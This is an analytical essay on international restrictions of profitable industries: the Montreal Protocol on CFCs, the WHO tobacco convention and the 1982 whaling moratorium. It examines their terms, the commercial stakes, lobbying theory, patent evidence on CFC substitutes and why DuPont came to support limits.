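# International prohibitions agreed despite large commercial stakes: CFCs, tobacco, whaling and what they imply for AI

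## What did the three agreements forbid, and what was at stake for business?

Governments have several times agreed to restrict a profitable industry. Three such agreements tend to come up when people ask whether states could prohibit some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and solvents. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 2003, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), which covers cigarettes and other tobacco products. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the treaty body that sets catch limits for whales, voted to halt commercial whaling. This halt is usually called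 the moratorium.

The three agreements are prohibitions only in a loose sense. The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs, the tobacco treaty leaves cigarettes legal, and the whaling decision set commercial catch limits at zero but let any member government opt out. Weak agreements are easier to reach than strong ones, so an industry's failure to stop a weak one is poor evidence that governments could have imposed a strong one.

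### What the texts required

The original text of the Protocol, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used mostly in fire extinguishers. Each industrial country had to freeze its use of the CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. It only had to freeze its use of the halons, from early 1992. Elimination appears in the preamble as an "ultimate objective". The Parties (the states bound by the treaty) could have cancelled the cut to 50% by a large enough majority.

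The CFC limits allowed some flexibility. Each country's limit applied to its total tonnage of CFCs, with each chemical weighted by its ozone-depleting potential (1.0 for the most common ones, 0.8 for the solvent CFC-113), so a country that gave up 8 tonnes of CFC-12 could use 10 more tonnes of CFC-113. Producing countries also had a separate limit on output. They could exceed it by 10% of their 1986 output, or 15% at the last stage, to supply developing countries or to shift production between plants in different countries. A producing country could therefore still lawfully make 65% of its 1986 volume in 1999. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay every step by ten years.

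Two clauses made the Protocol stricter than these numbers alone would have. One bars states from joining with reservations, which would exempt them from the parts they dislike. The other lets a two-thirds majority impose tighter limits on all Parties, including those outvoted, if consensus fails and the majority accounts for at least half of the Parties' total consumption. Governments later used this power to turn the cut into a phase-out.

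The FCTC mostly aims to reduce demand for tobacco. In the text that WHO (2003) put before its governing assembly, the firmest duties concern marketing. Each Party must impose a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years, though a Party whose constitution prevents a full ban need only restrict them. Within three years, health warnings must cover at least 30% of each pack's main faces and "should" cover half. Parties must also protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor workplaces, on public transport and in indoor public places, and must prohibit sales to minors.

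The Parties to the tobacco treaty recognise tax as an effective way to reduce smoking, but the treaty does not oblige them to impose one. Each "should" adopt measures that "may include" tax, without prejudice to its right to set its own taxes. No article forbids companies to make cigarettes or adults to buy them. Unusually for a treaty about a legal trade, it requires Parties to protect their health policies from the commercial interests of the tobacco industry.

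The whaling decision amended a treaty that states had concluded in 1946 to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry", according to its preamble (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946). The treaty includes a Schedule of catch limits, to which the International Whaling Commission added a sub-paragraph in 1982. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* states that catch limits for killing whales "for commercial purposes", from all stocks, "shall be zero" from the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coasts. The same sub-paragraph committed the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits, so the zero limit was formally provisional.

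The zero catch limit never applied to aboriginal subsistence whaling. The Commission wrote a separate rule for it, based on the maximum sustainable yield, which is the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year. If a stock is at or above the level that gives this yield, hunters may take up to 90% of the yield. If it is below that level, they may take only as many whales as will still let the stock recover.

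The larger gap is the objection, a formal notice by which a member exempts itself from a decision. Under the procedure in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998), an amendment takes effect for each government after ninety days unless a government objects. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1985) reports that the Japanese government requested a footnote to the tables of catch limits, stating that the zero limits "are not binding" on governments that had objected and not withdrawn their objections. Under the Protocol, by contrast, a state outvoted on tighter controls must comply or leave.

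| | Montreal Protocol | FCTC | Whaling moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed September 1987, in force January 1989 | Adopted May 2003, in force February 2005 | Voted 1982, in effect from the 1985/86 season |
| Legal form | Protocol to the Vienna Convention of 1985 | New treaty under WHO's constitution | Amendment to the Schedule of the 1946 convention |
| Decision rule | Binds states that ratify; needed at least 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | Two-thirds vote of the World Health Assembly; binds states that ratify | Three-quarters of members voting; binds members that do not object |
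| Main obligation | Cut use of five CFCs to 50% of the 1986 level by 1998/99; freeze three halons | Ban or restrict advertising; put warnings on packs; protect people from indoor smoke; prohibit sales to minors | Commercial catch limits of zero for all stocks |
| Exemptions | Ten-year delay for developing countries with low use; extra production allowances | Constitutional limits on advertising bans; taxes left to each Party | Aboriginal subsistence whaling; any government that objects |
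| Industry at the time | DuPont: about $600 million a year. Industry claim for all CFC-related business in the US (1975): over $8 billion and 200,000 jobs | Treaty gives no sales or job figures; its preamble notes rising world production | Amendment gives no sales or job figures; limits for the 1982/83 and 1983 seasons add up to somewhat over 10,000 whales |

### How much money was at stake

Two figures are commonly given for the CFC business, and one is more than ten times the other. The smaller is for DuPont, the American chemical company that was the largest CFC producer. Its CFC sales were about $600 million a year around the time of the treaty, some 2% of the company's total. DuPont held about half of the American market and 27% of the world market. If its share of sales matched its share of the market, producers worldwide sold roughly $2 billion of CFCs a year. *There's Money in the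 Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, gives a rounder and lower figure, calling CFCs "a billion-dollar-a-year product". By either estimate, the trade was modest for the chemical industry.

The larger figure comes from a DuPont spokesman in 1975, when American politicians were first considering limits on aerosol cans. He estimated that industry directly relevant to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 Americans, as Maxwell and Briscoe report. The dollar figure is over thirteen times DuPont's later sales, and the real gap is wider because American prices roughly doubled in the decade between the two figures.

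The $600 million is what one producer earned by selling CFCs, while the $8 billion covers the businesses that depended on them. The economy would lose that $8 billion only if CFCs had no substitute and those businesses shut down. If a substitute exists, refrigerator makers can keep operating at a somewhat higher cost and hardly any of the $8 billion is at risk, though a producer with no substitute to sell still loses its whole CFC business. The spokesman presented the larger figure as an estimate of size, but it rested on the assumption that CFCs couldn't be replaced, and the company had a strong incentive to make it large.

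The best measure in the 1982 amendment of what was at stake in whaling is the number of whales that could be caught. The International Whaling Commission attached catch limits for the 1982/83 season at sea and the 1983 season on the coasts. The listed figures add up to somewhat over 10,000 whales, of which 7,072 were minke whales, one of the smaller species, in the Southern Hemisphere. The true total was higher, because the table gives no figure for the minke stock of the northeastern Atlantic. In the Southern Hemisphere, the limits for sei, fin, blue, humpback and sperm whales were already zero. The moratorium therefore closed what remained of an industry that had lost most of its large species before the vote.

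Tobacco was by far the largest of the three businesses, and it was growing. The preamble to the FCTC records serious concern about rising consumption and production, especially in developing countries. The treaty defines the tobacco industry as manufacturers, wholesale distributors and importers, but WHO also has the Parties promote other ways to earn a living for growers, workers and individual sellers. A handful of manufacturers can easily coordinate their opposition. Farmers and shopkeepers are far more numerous and each has much less to spend on a campaign, though a minister in a tobacco-growing country may fear them more.

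### Why a few large losers can defeat many small winners

Treaties often fail to pass even when their benefits would exceed their costs. The classic explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group with a common interest may not act on it, even though all its members would gain. In a large group, some benefits, such as cleaner air or a lower tax, reach every member whether or not that member helped to win them. One person's contribution also makes almost no difference to whether the group succeeds. A self-interested member therefore contributes nothing, even when everyone in the group agrees about the goal and the means.

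Olson allowed that members can be brought to contribute if someone forces them to, or if an organisation offers them something that only contributors get. Doctors joined the American Medical Association in part for its journal and for help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of their membership.

In a small group, by contrast, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough for that member to pay for the whole campaign. Olson called such a group "privileged". Even then, the members usually do less than would be best for the group, and the largest member tends to pay more than its share.

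Most industries consist of few firms, so Olson expected industries to lobby well and consumers to lobby badly. His evidence comes from the mid-twentieth-century United States. Of 1,247 organisations that filed reports under the lobbying laws, 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These counts show which groups organise, but they don't establish whether those groups get what they want. Olson also limited his argument in a way that people who cite him often leave out. Business as a whole is a large group and has the same trouble organising as any other large group, and he judged that its two national federations had no more power than the main organisations of workers, doctors or farmers. We should therefore expect a treaty aimed at one product to meet determined opposition from the firms that make it, and much less from other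 businesses.

Treaties give some industries a further advantage, because states negotiate them and can generally refuse to join. An industry that would lose a worldwide vote can still win by persuading the one or two governments whose absence would make the treaty pointless. But an industry that matters greatly to a small country may lose even with that country's loyal support.

Whether powerful firms oppose or support a regulation depends on who bears its costs and who benefits. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, distinguished two situations, drawing on environmental cases that included the Montreal Protocol. In "Olsonian" situations, the benefits are spread thinly over many people and the costs fall on a few, who organise against the regulation, so it tends to be unstable. In "Stiglerian" situations, the regulated firms themselves benefit while the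 costs are spread thinly over others, and the regulation tends to last. The second term refers to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often seek regulation because they profit from it.

In an earlier conference paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, Oye and Maxwell (1993) acknowledge that rules of the second kind can work as a cartel, at the expense of consumers and of companies that would like to enter the market. For Olsonian cases, both papers recommend compensating the powerful losers enough that they stop fighting.

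Oye and Maxwell were writing mainly about how well regulation works once it exists. Using their distinction to explain why governments adopt a treaty goes beyond their main argument, but it is plausible because the same firms lobby before and after adoption.

### An invented example

Suppose a treaty would ban a product that five firms make, and each firm would lose $100 million. The treaty would also spare 200 million people a small harm, and avoiding it is worth $5 to each of them. The gains would total $1 billion, twice the firms' combined loss of $500 million.

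If $10 million of lobbying raises the chance of defeating the treaty by 20 percentage points, the expected benefit to a firm with $100 million at stake is $20 million. That firm would pay for all the lobbying even if its four rivals paid nothing. The expected benefit to all five firms together is $100 million.

A citizen who spent an hour writing to a minister would gain only $5 even if the letter were certain to decide the matter, and one letter barely changes the odds. Citizens could match the firm's $10 million by giving five cents each, but collecting each contribution would cost more than that. So the minister hears from the firms in detail, with lawyers and forecasts of job losses, and hardly at all from the public.

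The firms may win, then, but they won't necessarily. People may care about the harm for reasons beyond their own $5, an existing organisation may take up the cause, or officials may do the calculation themselves. Compensating the firms would also work in principle. A tax of $2.50 a head would raise $500 million, enough to cover all five firms' losses and leave every citizen $2.50 better off. The difficulty is passing the tax and stopping other firms from entering the trade just to be paid to leave it.

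Now suppose one of the five firms owns a substitute. It costs more, so nobody buys it while the old product is on sale. Under the treaty, this firm still loses $100 million on the old product but earns $180 million on the substitute, for a net gain of $80 million. If the public pays the $180 million through higher prices, each person's benefit falls from $5 to $4.10. The treaty's overall benefit is still $500 million, because the public gains $820 million, the owner of the substitute gains $80 million, and the other four firms together lose $400 million.

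The total at stake is the same, but the lobbying has changed. The treaty now has a rich supporter that can act alone and knows the industry's costs from the inside. The other four firms will struggle to argue that the world can't do without the product while a rival is offering to replace it. But the opposing firms still have five times as much at stake as the supporter, so one defector doesn't guarantee a treaty. The defector can narrow the gap by licensing its substitute. If that cuts each rival's loss to $20 million, and the fees leave the defector's own gain unchanged, each side has $80 million at stake.

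The public pays for the substitute. A rule may be worth having even if a firm backs it so that it can charge more.

### Three conditions, and how a case could fail them

The example contains the three conditions people most often draw from the ozone story: a substitute exists, the losers cannot block the agreement, and some firms break with their industry. All three are easy to find in hindsight, because after any success one can point to a product that later filled the gap and conclude that the losers were weak because they lost. Each condition is therefore worth testing only if it rests on facts from before the agreement. A condition is not necessary if an agreement was reached without it, and not sufficient if a treaty failed even though the condition was met.

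A substitute is a product or method that serves the same need as the prohibited one at a price buyers will accept. It counts as available if, when governments adopted the agreement, suppliers were already selling it or had good reason to say they could deliver it by the agreement's deadlines. It does not count as available if it turned up only afterwards, covered only a minor part of the old product's uses, or was priced so high that buyers would have refused it even with the old product gone. A way to help people give up a product does not count as a substitute for it.

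In the second condition, "few" refers to the governments willing to act for the losers, not to the number of losing firms. By Olson's argument, having few firms is a strength, since five firms organise better than five thousand. Testing the condition therefore means identifying the states where the losing firms or workers had political influence, and checking whether those states could have blocked the agreement under its own rules. States with more than a third of the world's 1986 consumption could have kept the Montreal Protocol from entering into force by staying out. A little over a quarter of the votes could have blocked the moratorium. A case fails the condition if the losers had enough backing to block the agreement and it passed anyway, perhaps because somebody paid them. If the losers lacked the votes but could exempt themselves afterwards, the condition explains why the decision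 passed but not whether it bound them.

Industry defection means that one or more firms in the threatened industry support the restriction while others resist it. A defecting firm must publicly support a binding limit before governments settle the text. It must also have a large enough share of the market that it gives something up by doing so or changes what governments believe is possible. The definition excludes companies that sign up once the outcome is certain and those that offer a voluntary code in the hope of avoiding a law. It also excludes cases where the whole industry changes position together, because the cause to look for is then whatever moved every firm at once.

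## Did substitutes for CFCs exist before the treaty?

Two common accounts of the Montreal Protocol disagree about whether substitutes for CFCs existed before the treaty. In one, chemical companies already had substitutes when governments met in Montreal, so a promise to cut CFCs cost them little. The New York Times took this view in 2002, calling substitutes "readily available", and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. In the other account, the treaty caused companies to develop the substitutes. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, held that the Protocol moved industry in directions that had looked impossible two years earlier.

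In 1987 the substitute molecules existed but most of the products did not, and the companies had fairly good reason to think they could make them in time. This evidence fits neither account very well. The first implies that governments can prohibit only what an industry is nearly ready to give up, while the second implies that a prohibition can lead companies to develop substitutes.

### What chemists knew by 1987

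CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and the chlorine destroys ozone. The obvious way to make a safer chemical is to replace chlorine atoms with hydrogen. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) that harms ozone less. Replacing both gives HFC-32, one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone.

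Chemists had known about most of the possible substitutes for decades before the treaty. There were few candidates, because a replacement had to resemble a CFC closely to do the same work. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) traces the first patents on such molecules to the 1930s. Companies were already making and selling two of them, HCFC-22 on a large scale and HCFC-142b on a small scale.

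Before the treaty, companies had identified possible substitutes for CFCs but had done little of the work needed to turn them into products. For most candidates, nobody knew whether years of exposure would make workers ill, or how to make thousands of tonnes of the chemical cheaply. Substitutes also had to work in refrigerators, which cool by evaporating a fluid and then compressing it back into a liquid. Engineers design the compressor, seals and lubricating oil around one particular fluid, and HCFC-142b, for instance, behaved too differently from the CFCs to work in existing designs. The three most promising candidates, HFC-134a, HCFC-141b and HCFC-123, had vapour pressures close to those of the CFCs they would replace, but no company had commercial experience with any of them.

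Some companies had begun developing substitutes in the 1970s and then stopped. DuPont spent $3 million to $4 million a year on them in the mid-1970s and nothing in the early 1980s. By the end of the 1970s its scientists had identified several replacements, but Maxwell and Briscoe report that all were too toxic or too costly. Other manufacturers closed their programmes around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no government seemed likely to require them. Richard Heckert, a DuPont executive, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

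### Why aerosol cans were the easy case

People who say that substitutes were ready are often thinking of spray cans, where the CFC only pushed the contents out. A hand pump could do that too, and a deodorant maker could sell a roll-on instead. Both were cheap, and neither needed a new chemical.

Governments acted on aerosols without waiting for a treaty. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries took similar steps. In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to freeze the remaining uses, mainly refrigeration, foams and solvents, but American industry blocked the proposal.

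Within a three-year period, the United States tried to regulate CFCs in different uses and succeeded only where substitutes were cheap. This is decent evidence that substitutes matter, but other factors may also have contributed. In the early 1980s, scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation in general.

The aerosol bans also did nothing to encourage substitutes for uses where CFCs were harder to replace. The number of patents on possible refrigerants, foam-blowing agents and solvents stayed low and flat after 1978. Companies could comply with the bans by fitting pumps to their spray cans, so they had no reason to pay for toxicity tests on chemicals such as HFC-134a.

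### Counting patents before and after 1987

Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, concludes in a 2025 article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* that the treaty caused research on the harder substitutes. The detailed estimates come from her June 2023 manuscript, which she completed three days before the journal accepted the article.

Dugoua began with 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve come from a scientific report of December 1988, and the other two, both for foams, come from histories of the treaty. She collected every English name for each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names) and searched for them in 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles. At least one of the 14 appeared in 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. She dated each patent by its application date, which is closer to the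 invention than the grant date.

After 1987, patents on HFC-134a rose from about one a year to about 30, and those on HCFC-123 from fewer than 3 to more than 22. But chemical patenting might have grown in those years anyway, so Dugoua compared CFC substitutes with chemicals that the treaty did not cover. She used hazardous air pollutants, a group of 171 substances, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that American law regulates because they are dangerous to health or the environment. They have nothing to do with ozone, but some of their many industrial uses are similar to those of CFC substitutes. She left out three that firms had proposed as CFC substitutes, then chose the 28 whose patent counts had followed the trend most similar to that of the substitutes before 1987.

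Her main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose patents on an average substitute rose from 5 to 30 a year, while patents on an average comparison chemical rose from 5 to 9. The method would credit the treaty with 21 extra patents a year, because the comparison group suggests that 4 of the 25 would have come anyway. Written as an equation, the model is

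patents on molecule *m* in year *t* = molecule effect + year effect + β × (1 if *m* is a substitute and *t* is after 1987) + topic controls + error.

The molecule effect accounts for some chemicals always attracting more patents than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all of them at once. The topic controls come from software that sorts the words of each document into themes, and they keep a boom in, say, polymer research from being mistaken for an effect of the treaty. Dugoua estimates β, the treaty's effect, at 21 additional patents per molecule per year for 1988–1992, a rise of almost 400% over the earlier average of 5.4.

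Dugoua notes that this method treats the 14 molecules as independent, although nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one of them, so a single invention can count several times. Her second method, synthetic control, counts each patent once and compares the total for all 14 molecules with that for a weighted mix of pollutants. The weights are chosen so that the mix tracks the substitutes as closely as possible up to 1985, and the gap that opens after 1987 is the estimated effect. To check whether such gaps were common, Dugoua repeated the exercise on each pollutant as if the treaty had covered it. From about 1989, the gap for the substitutes was larger than most of the others.

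| Method | What it counts | Extra patents a year | Extra articles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, no comparison group | Each molecule | About 30 (551%) | About 13 (594%) |
| Difference-in-differences | Each molecule | 21 (almost 400%) | 13 (576%, rounded to 500% in the summary) |
| Synthetic control | All 14 together | 84 (135%) | 49 (177%) |

The smaller figures are a better guide to total research. Multiplying 21 patents by 14 molecules would give 294 extra patents a year, but the count without duplicates is 84. The estimate of 21 patents also depends on the sample, which leaves out years in which no patent mentions a molecule because the topic controls don't exist for those years. Including those years lowers the estimate to about 16.5 patents, still three times the earlier average.

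Dugoua concluded in her 2021 working paper, which has the same headline figures, that the treaty regime triggered "almost all" of the science and innovation on substitutes. That seems too strong. If patents rose by 135%, the extra ones make up a little over half of the new total, so on her own more cautious estimate, a large part of the patenting would have happened without the treaty.

The estimates also combine the effects of everything that followed the signing, including ratification, the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992, and the American law of 1990 that put them into effect, so they can't isolate the effect of the 50% cut. The list of molecules dates mostly from 1988, so it favours candidates that still looked good after the signing and would omit those researched in the 1970s that turned out to be dead ends.

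Public alarm could also explain the rise in patents, because scientists tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs in March 1988, only six months after countries signed the treaty. But Dugoua looked at six substitutes with purely industrial uses, such as large chillers and precision cleaning, and patents on almost all of them rose sharply too, so consumer pressure is an unlikely explanation. The same science could still have led companies to expect stricter rules, with or without the treaty.

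### Could companies have hidden their inventions?

A patent count would be misleading if companies had found substitutes earlier and kept them secret. They had a motive to do so, since admitting that a substitute worked would have invited regulation. European producers suspected DuPont of hiding substitutes when it supported limits in 1986.

Dugoua reasons that if companies had been keeping finished substitutes secret, they would have hurried to patent them once the treaty was signed and a market was certain. Several were working on the same molecules, so each risked a rival filing first. This would have produced a burst of applications in the months after September 1987. She plotted applications by month to the end of 1989 and found a gradual climb with no burst. The pattern was much the same for companies with earlier patents on substitutes as for newcomers. Of the 566 firms that patented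 after 1987, 87% had never patented on these molecules before, and they filed 43% of the patents.

A chemical company would have had difficulty keeping a substitute secret in any case. To show that a solvent cleans circuit boards, the company has to test it with an electronics manufacturer, which then knows about it.

The test is good at detecting finished inventions that companies were holding back, but less good at detecting know-how they never meant to patent, such as how to keep a catalyst working. Companies might also have spread out their filings, since the United States ratified the treaty only in April 1988 and the treaty took effect in 1989. One sign of a head start is that, in the weeks after the signing, DuPont and its American rival Allied each applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily.

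Those early filings support the strongest version of the "technology first" account, in which the prospect of a new business made DuPont willing to back regulation. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a way to make it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives just before and after the signing.

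The dates are compatible with Dugoua's counts. A 1980 patent on one manufacturing process shows that DuPont could make HFC-134a, but not that the chemical was safe to breathe, that a car's air conditioner could run on it for ten years, or that anyone would buy it. Suitable lubricants were also needed. Few or no patents on substitutes concerned lubricants before 1987, but they became an important category afterwards. The total of 20 applications combines those made before the signing with those made after it, so it can't show whether the substitutes or the treaty came first. Dugoua finds that DuPont and Allied applied for most of their patents after 1989.

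DuPont's spending also shows that most of the work on substitutes was still to come in 1987, although the company had a useful lead. DuPont told its shareholders that by 1993 it had invested more than $500 million in alternatives and was making them at eight plants. At the rate it was spending in the mid-1970s, investing that much would have taken over a century.

### Who would pay ten times the price?

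By the time of the negotiations, substitutes were expected to cost more than manufacturers had thought around 1981. Maxwell and Briscoe give a projection of 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, up from 2 to 5 times.

Customers could bear a higher price for the chemical because it is a small part of what they buy. For example, if a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFC, a fluid that costs ten times as much would add $18 to the price. That is an increase of less than 4%, which would deter few buyers.

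Yet no manufacturer would have switched alone, because its refrigerators would have cost $18 more than a competitor's without keeping food any colder. If a rule made every manufacturer switch, none would lose sales to the others. The industry worried more about equipment people already owned. A car or an office building with a CFC cooling system might need expensive alterations, or a new system, long before the old one wore out. Companies therefore cared a good deal about the timetable and preferred to introduce new chemicals along with new models.

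Electronics manufacturers used CFC-113 to wash circuit boards after soldering, which removed the residue of flux, the substance that helps solder stick. Many switched to washing with water and detergents. Others adopted "no-clean" soldering, in which the flux leaves so little residue that the board needs no washing. These methods took engineering effort, but they didn't depend on a chemical company inventing a new solvent, and no-clean soldering saved a step in production. Dugoua's patent counts don't include either method because she searched only for HCFCs and HFCs.

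The Protocol limited only each country's weighted total of CFCs, so when electronics firms gave up CFC-113, they left room for more CFC-12 in refrigerators. Recycling and plugging leaks helped in the same way, as did pump sprays in countries that still allowed CFC aerosols. A country could therefore get a good part of the way to a 50% cut without replacing the refrigerant in its air conditioners.

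### A modest first step

In 1987, substitutes were therefore "available" for a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, but not for a complete ban. The cheap measures covered part of the cut, and industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes for the rest within about five years. The negotiators who wanted a complete ban in 1987 failed to get it. Governments agreed to eliminate CFCs only in the amendments of 1990 and 1992, after companies had begun serious work on substitutes.

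Dugoua uses this sequence to respond to a pessimistic result in economics. In 1994 Scott Barrett modelled countries that each pay for their own pollution cuts but share the benefits, so each is tempted to let the others pay. He found that many countries will join and keep to an agreement only when cuts are cheap, in which case they would have made most of the cuts anyway. The Montreal Protocol became a standard example of such an agreement.

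Barrett's model holds the cost of cutting pollution constant. Dugoua's 2021 version lets it fall with experience:

*c*ₜ = *c*ₜ₋₁ × (1 − *r*)^(*q*ₜ₋₁)

Here *c* is the cost of cutting one more unit, *q* is the number of units that countries cut in a period, and *r* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If *r* is 2% and countries cut 20 units in the first period, *c* in the second period falls to 0.98^20, or about two-thirds, of its earlier level. A target that was too expensive in 1987 can therefore become affordable by 1990. This can work even if the first agreement is modest, but companies must believe that it will bind them. The Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that had not joined helped persuade them.

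The model shows that such a ratchet is possible, but Dugoua assumes the learning rate rather than measuring it, and more patents are only indirect evidence of lower costs. The ozone case also favoured learning, because chemists knew in 1987 roughly which molecules to work on. A modest limit gives companies a reason to look for substitutes but can't guarantee that any exist.

### HFCs and the climate

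Companies did find substitutes, including HFCs, which contain no chlorine and so spare the ozone layer. But many HFCs trap hundreds to thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Du Toit (2023), in *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, puts the figure at 1,360 for HFC-134a, the most abundant HFC. Air conditioning and refrigeration account for over 80% of HFC use, and demand for both keeps growing.

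CFC-12 is a stronger greenhouse gas than HFC-134a, so the switch did not harm the climate. The harm came from building a growing industry on HFCs when gases with much less effect on the climate might have worked.

In 2016, the Parties to the Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs as well. The Kigali Amendment phases them down by 80 to 85% over about three decades, with later dates for developing countries. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) reports that by 2100 the amendment should avoid emissions equal to 5.6 to 8.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and up to 0.4°C of warming.

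This time the substitutes were further along when governments signed. A year before Kigali, the American climate policy institute C2ES (2015) noted that companies in developing countries were already making low-warming alternatives on a significant scale, or planning to. It also expected manufacturers there to need them soon, because richer countries with HFC limits would stop importing appliances containing HFCs.

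Some specialists now think the timetable is too slow. In *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment*, Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that quicker cuts would cost less than the agreed schedule. Others doubt that governments can enforce even that schedule. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, points to unexpected emissions of CFC-11 discovered in 2018, years after it was phased out, and to record atmospheric levels of HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22 (EIA 2025).

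## Why did DuPont and its rivals come to support limits on CFCs?

Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so companies could sell them only if governments restricted CFCs. A company with promising substitutes therefore had a reason to want restrictions. Yet DuPont, which had several candidates, opposed further rules until 1986. It then supported a worldwide limit on emissions, and in 1988 it called for an end to CFCs.

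### From a pledge to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. DuPont responded in a New York Times advertisement of 30 June 1975, promising to stop production "should reputable evidence show" that some CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. The pledge, quoted in *Du Pont*, a case study hostile to the company, left open who would judge the evidence. Meanwhile, DuPont asked Congress to delay any rules for two or three years and joined other companies in spending $3 million to $5 million on academic research.

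Consumers acted before the research was finished. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC propellants, and other companies followed. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the federal government banned most CFC aerosols, which left American producers with more capacity than they could use and unable to raise prices. Prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade, and in the early 1980s DuPont earned only about 3% on its CFC sales after tax. European producers such as Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for spray cans. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban.

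When the EPA proposed in 1980 to restrict the remaining uses of CFCs, DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied for CFC producers and the manufacturers who bought from them. DuPont argued that any further controls should be international. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the Alliance was needed to defeat the EPA's proposal, because public interest had faded after the aerosol ban. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences also lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 16% to between 2 and 4%.

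In 1985, British scientists reported an ozone "hole" over Antarctica. Each spring, ozone fell by about 40% over an area the size of the United States. Nobody had forecast such a large loss, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes caused it. The hole influenced governments before scientists settled that question. Rowland told the Los Angeles Times, in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, that it "got the governments to believe there is a problem". In 1986 Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. His officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up.

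That June, two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, began to reassess the evidence. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the loss of aerosol sales, and DuPont expected production to keep rising by several per cent a year. Almost every scenario they tested ended in significant ozone loss. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported a treaty to limit worldwide emissions. Joseph Glas, who ran its CFC division, wrote that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth.

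DuPont supported a cap on CFCs but saw no case for a deep cut. When governments adopted the 50% cut a year later, a company spokeswoman said there was no need for it. On 22 February 1988, three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its pledge. Richard Heckert, by then the chairman, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists NASA had assembled, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March Heckert told the senators that DuPont would phase out CFCs, though he gave no date, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

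### How well does each explanation fit?

DuPont has always credited the science, and in a later account it described its 1988 decision as voluntary, unilateral and based on the panel's report. The timing of events in March 1988 supports this. McFarland was the panel's only industry member, and DuPont's own analysis showed that the rate of ozone destruction could more than double over the next century under the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

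Scientific evidence explains the 1986 change much less well. Glas wrote that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years, and he did not mention the ozone hole. Researchers obtained strong evidence linking the hole to chlorine only around the time governments signed the treaty. The European producers could read the same papers as DuPont but kept resisting limits.

Fear of American regulation better explains the shift in 1986. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. Government officials also expected regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987) asks whether the treaty was likely to take effect within the time officials expected for EPA regulation. DuPont could reasonably prefer a mild treaty to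 a severe American rule.

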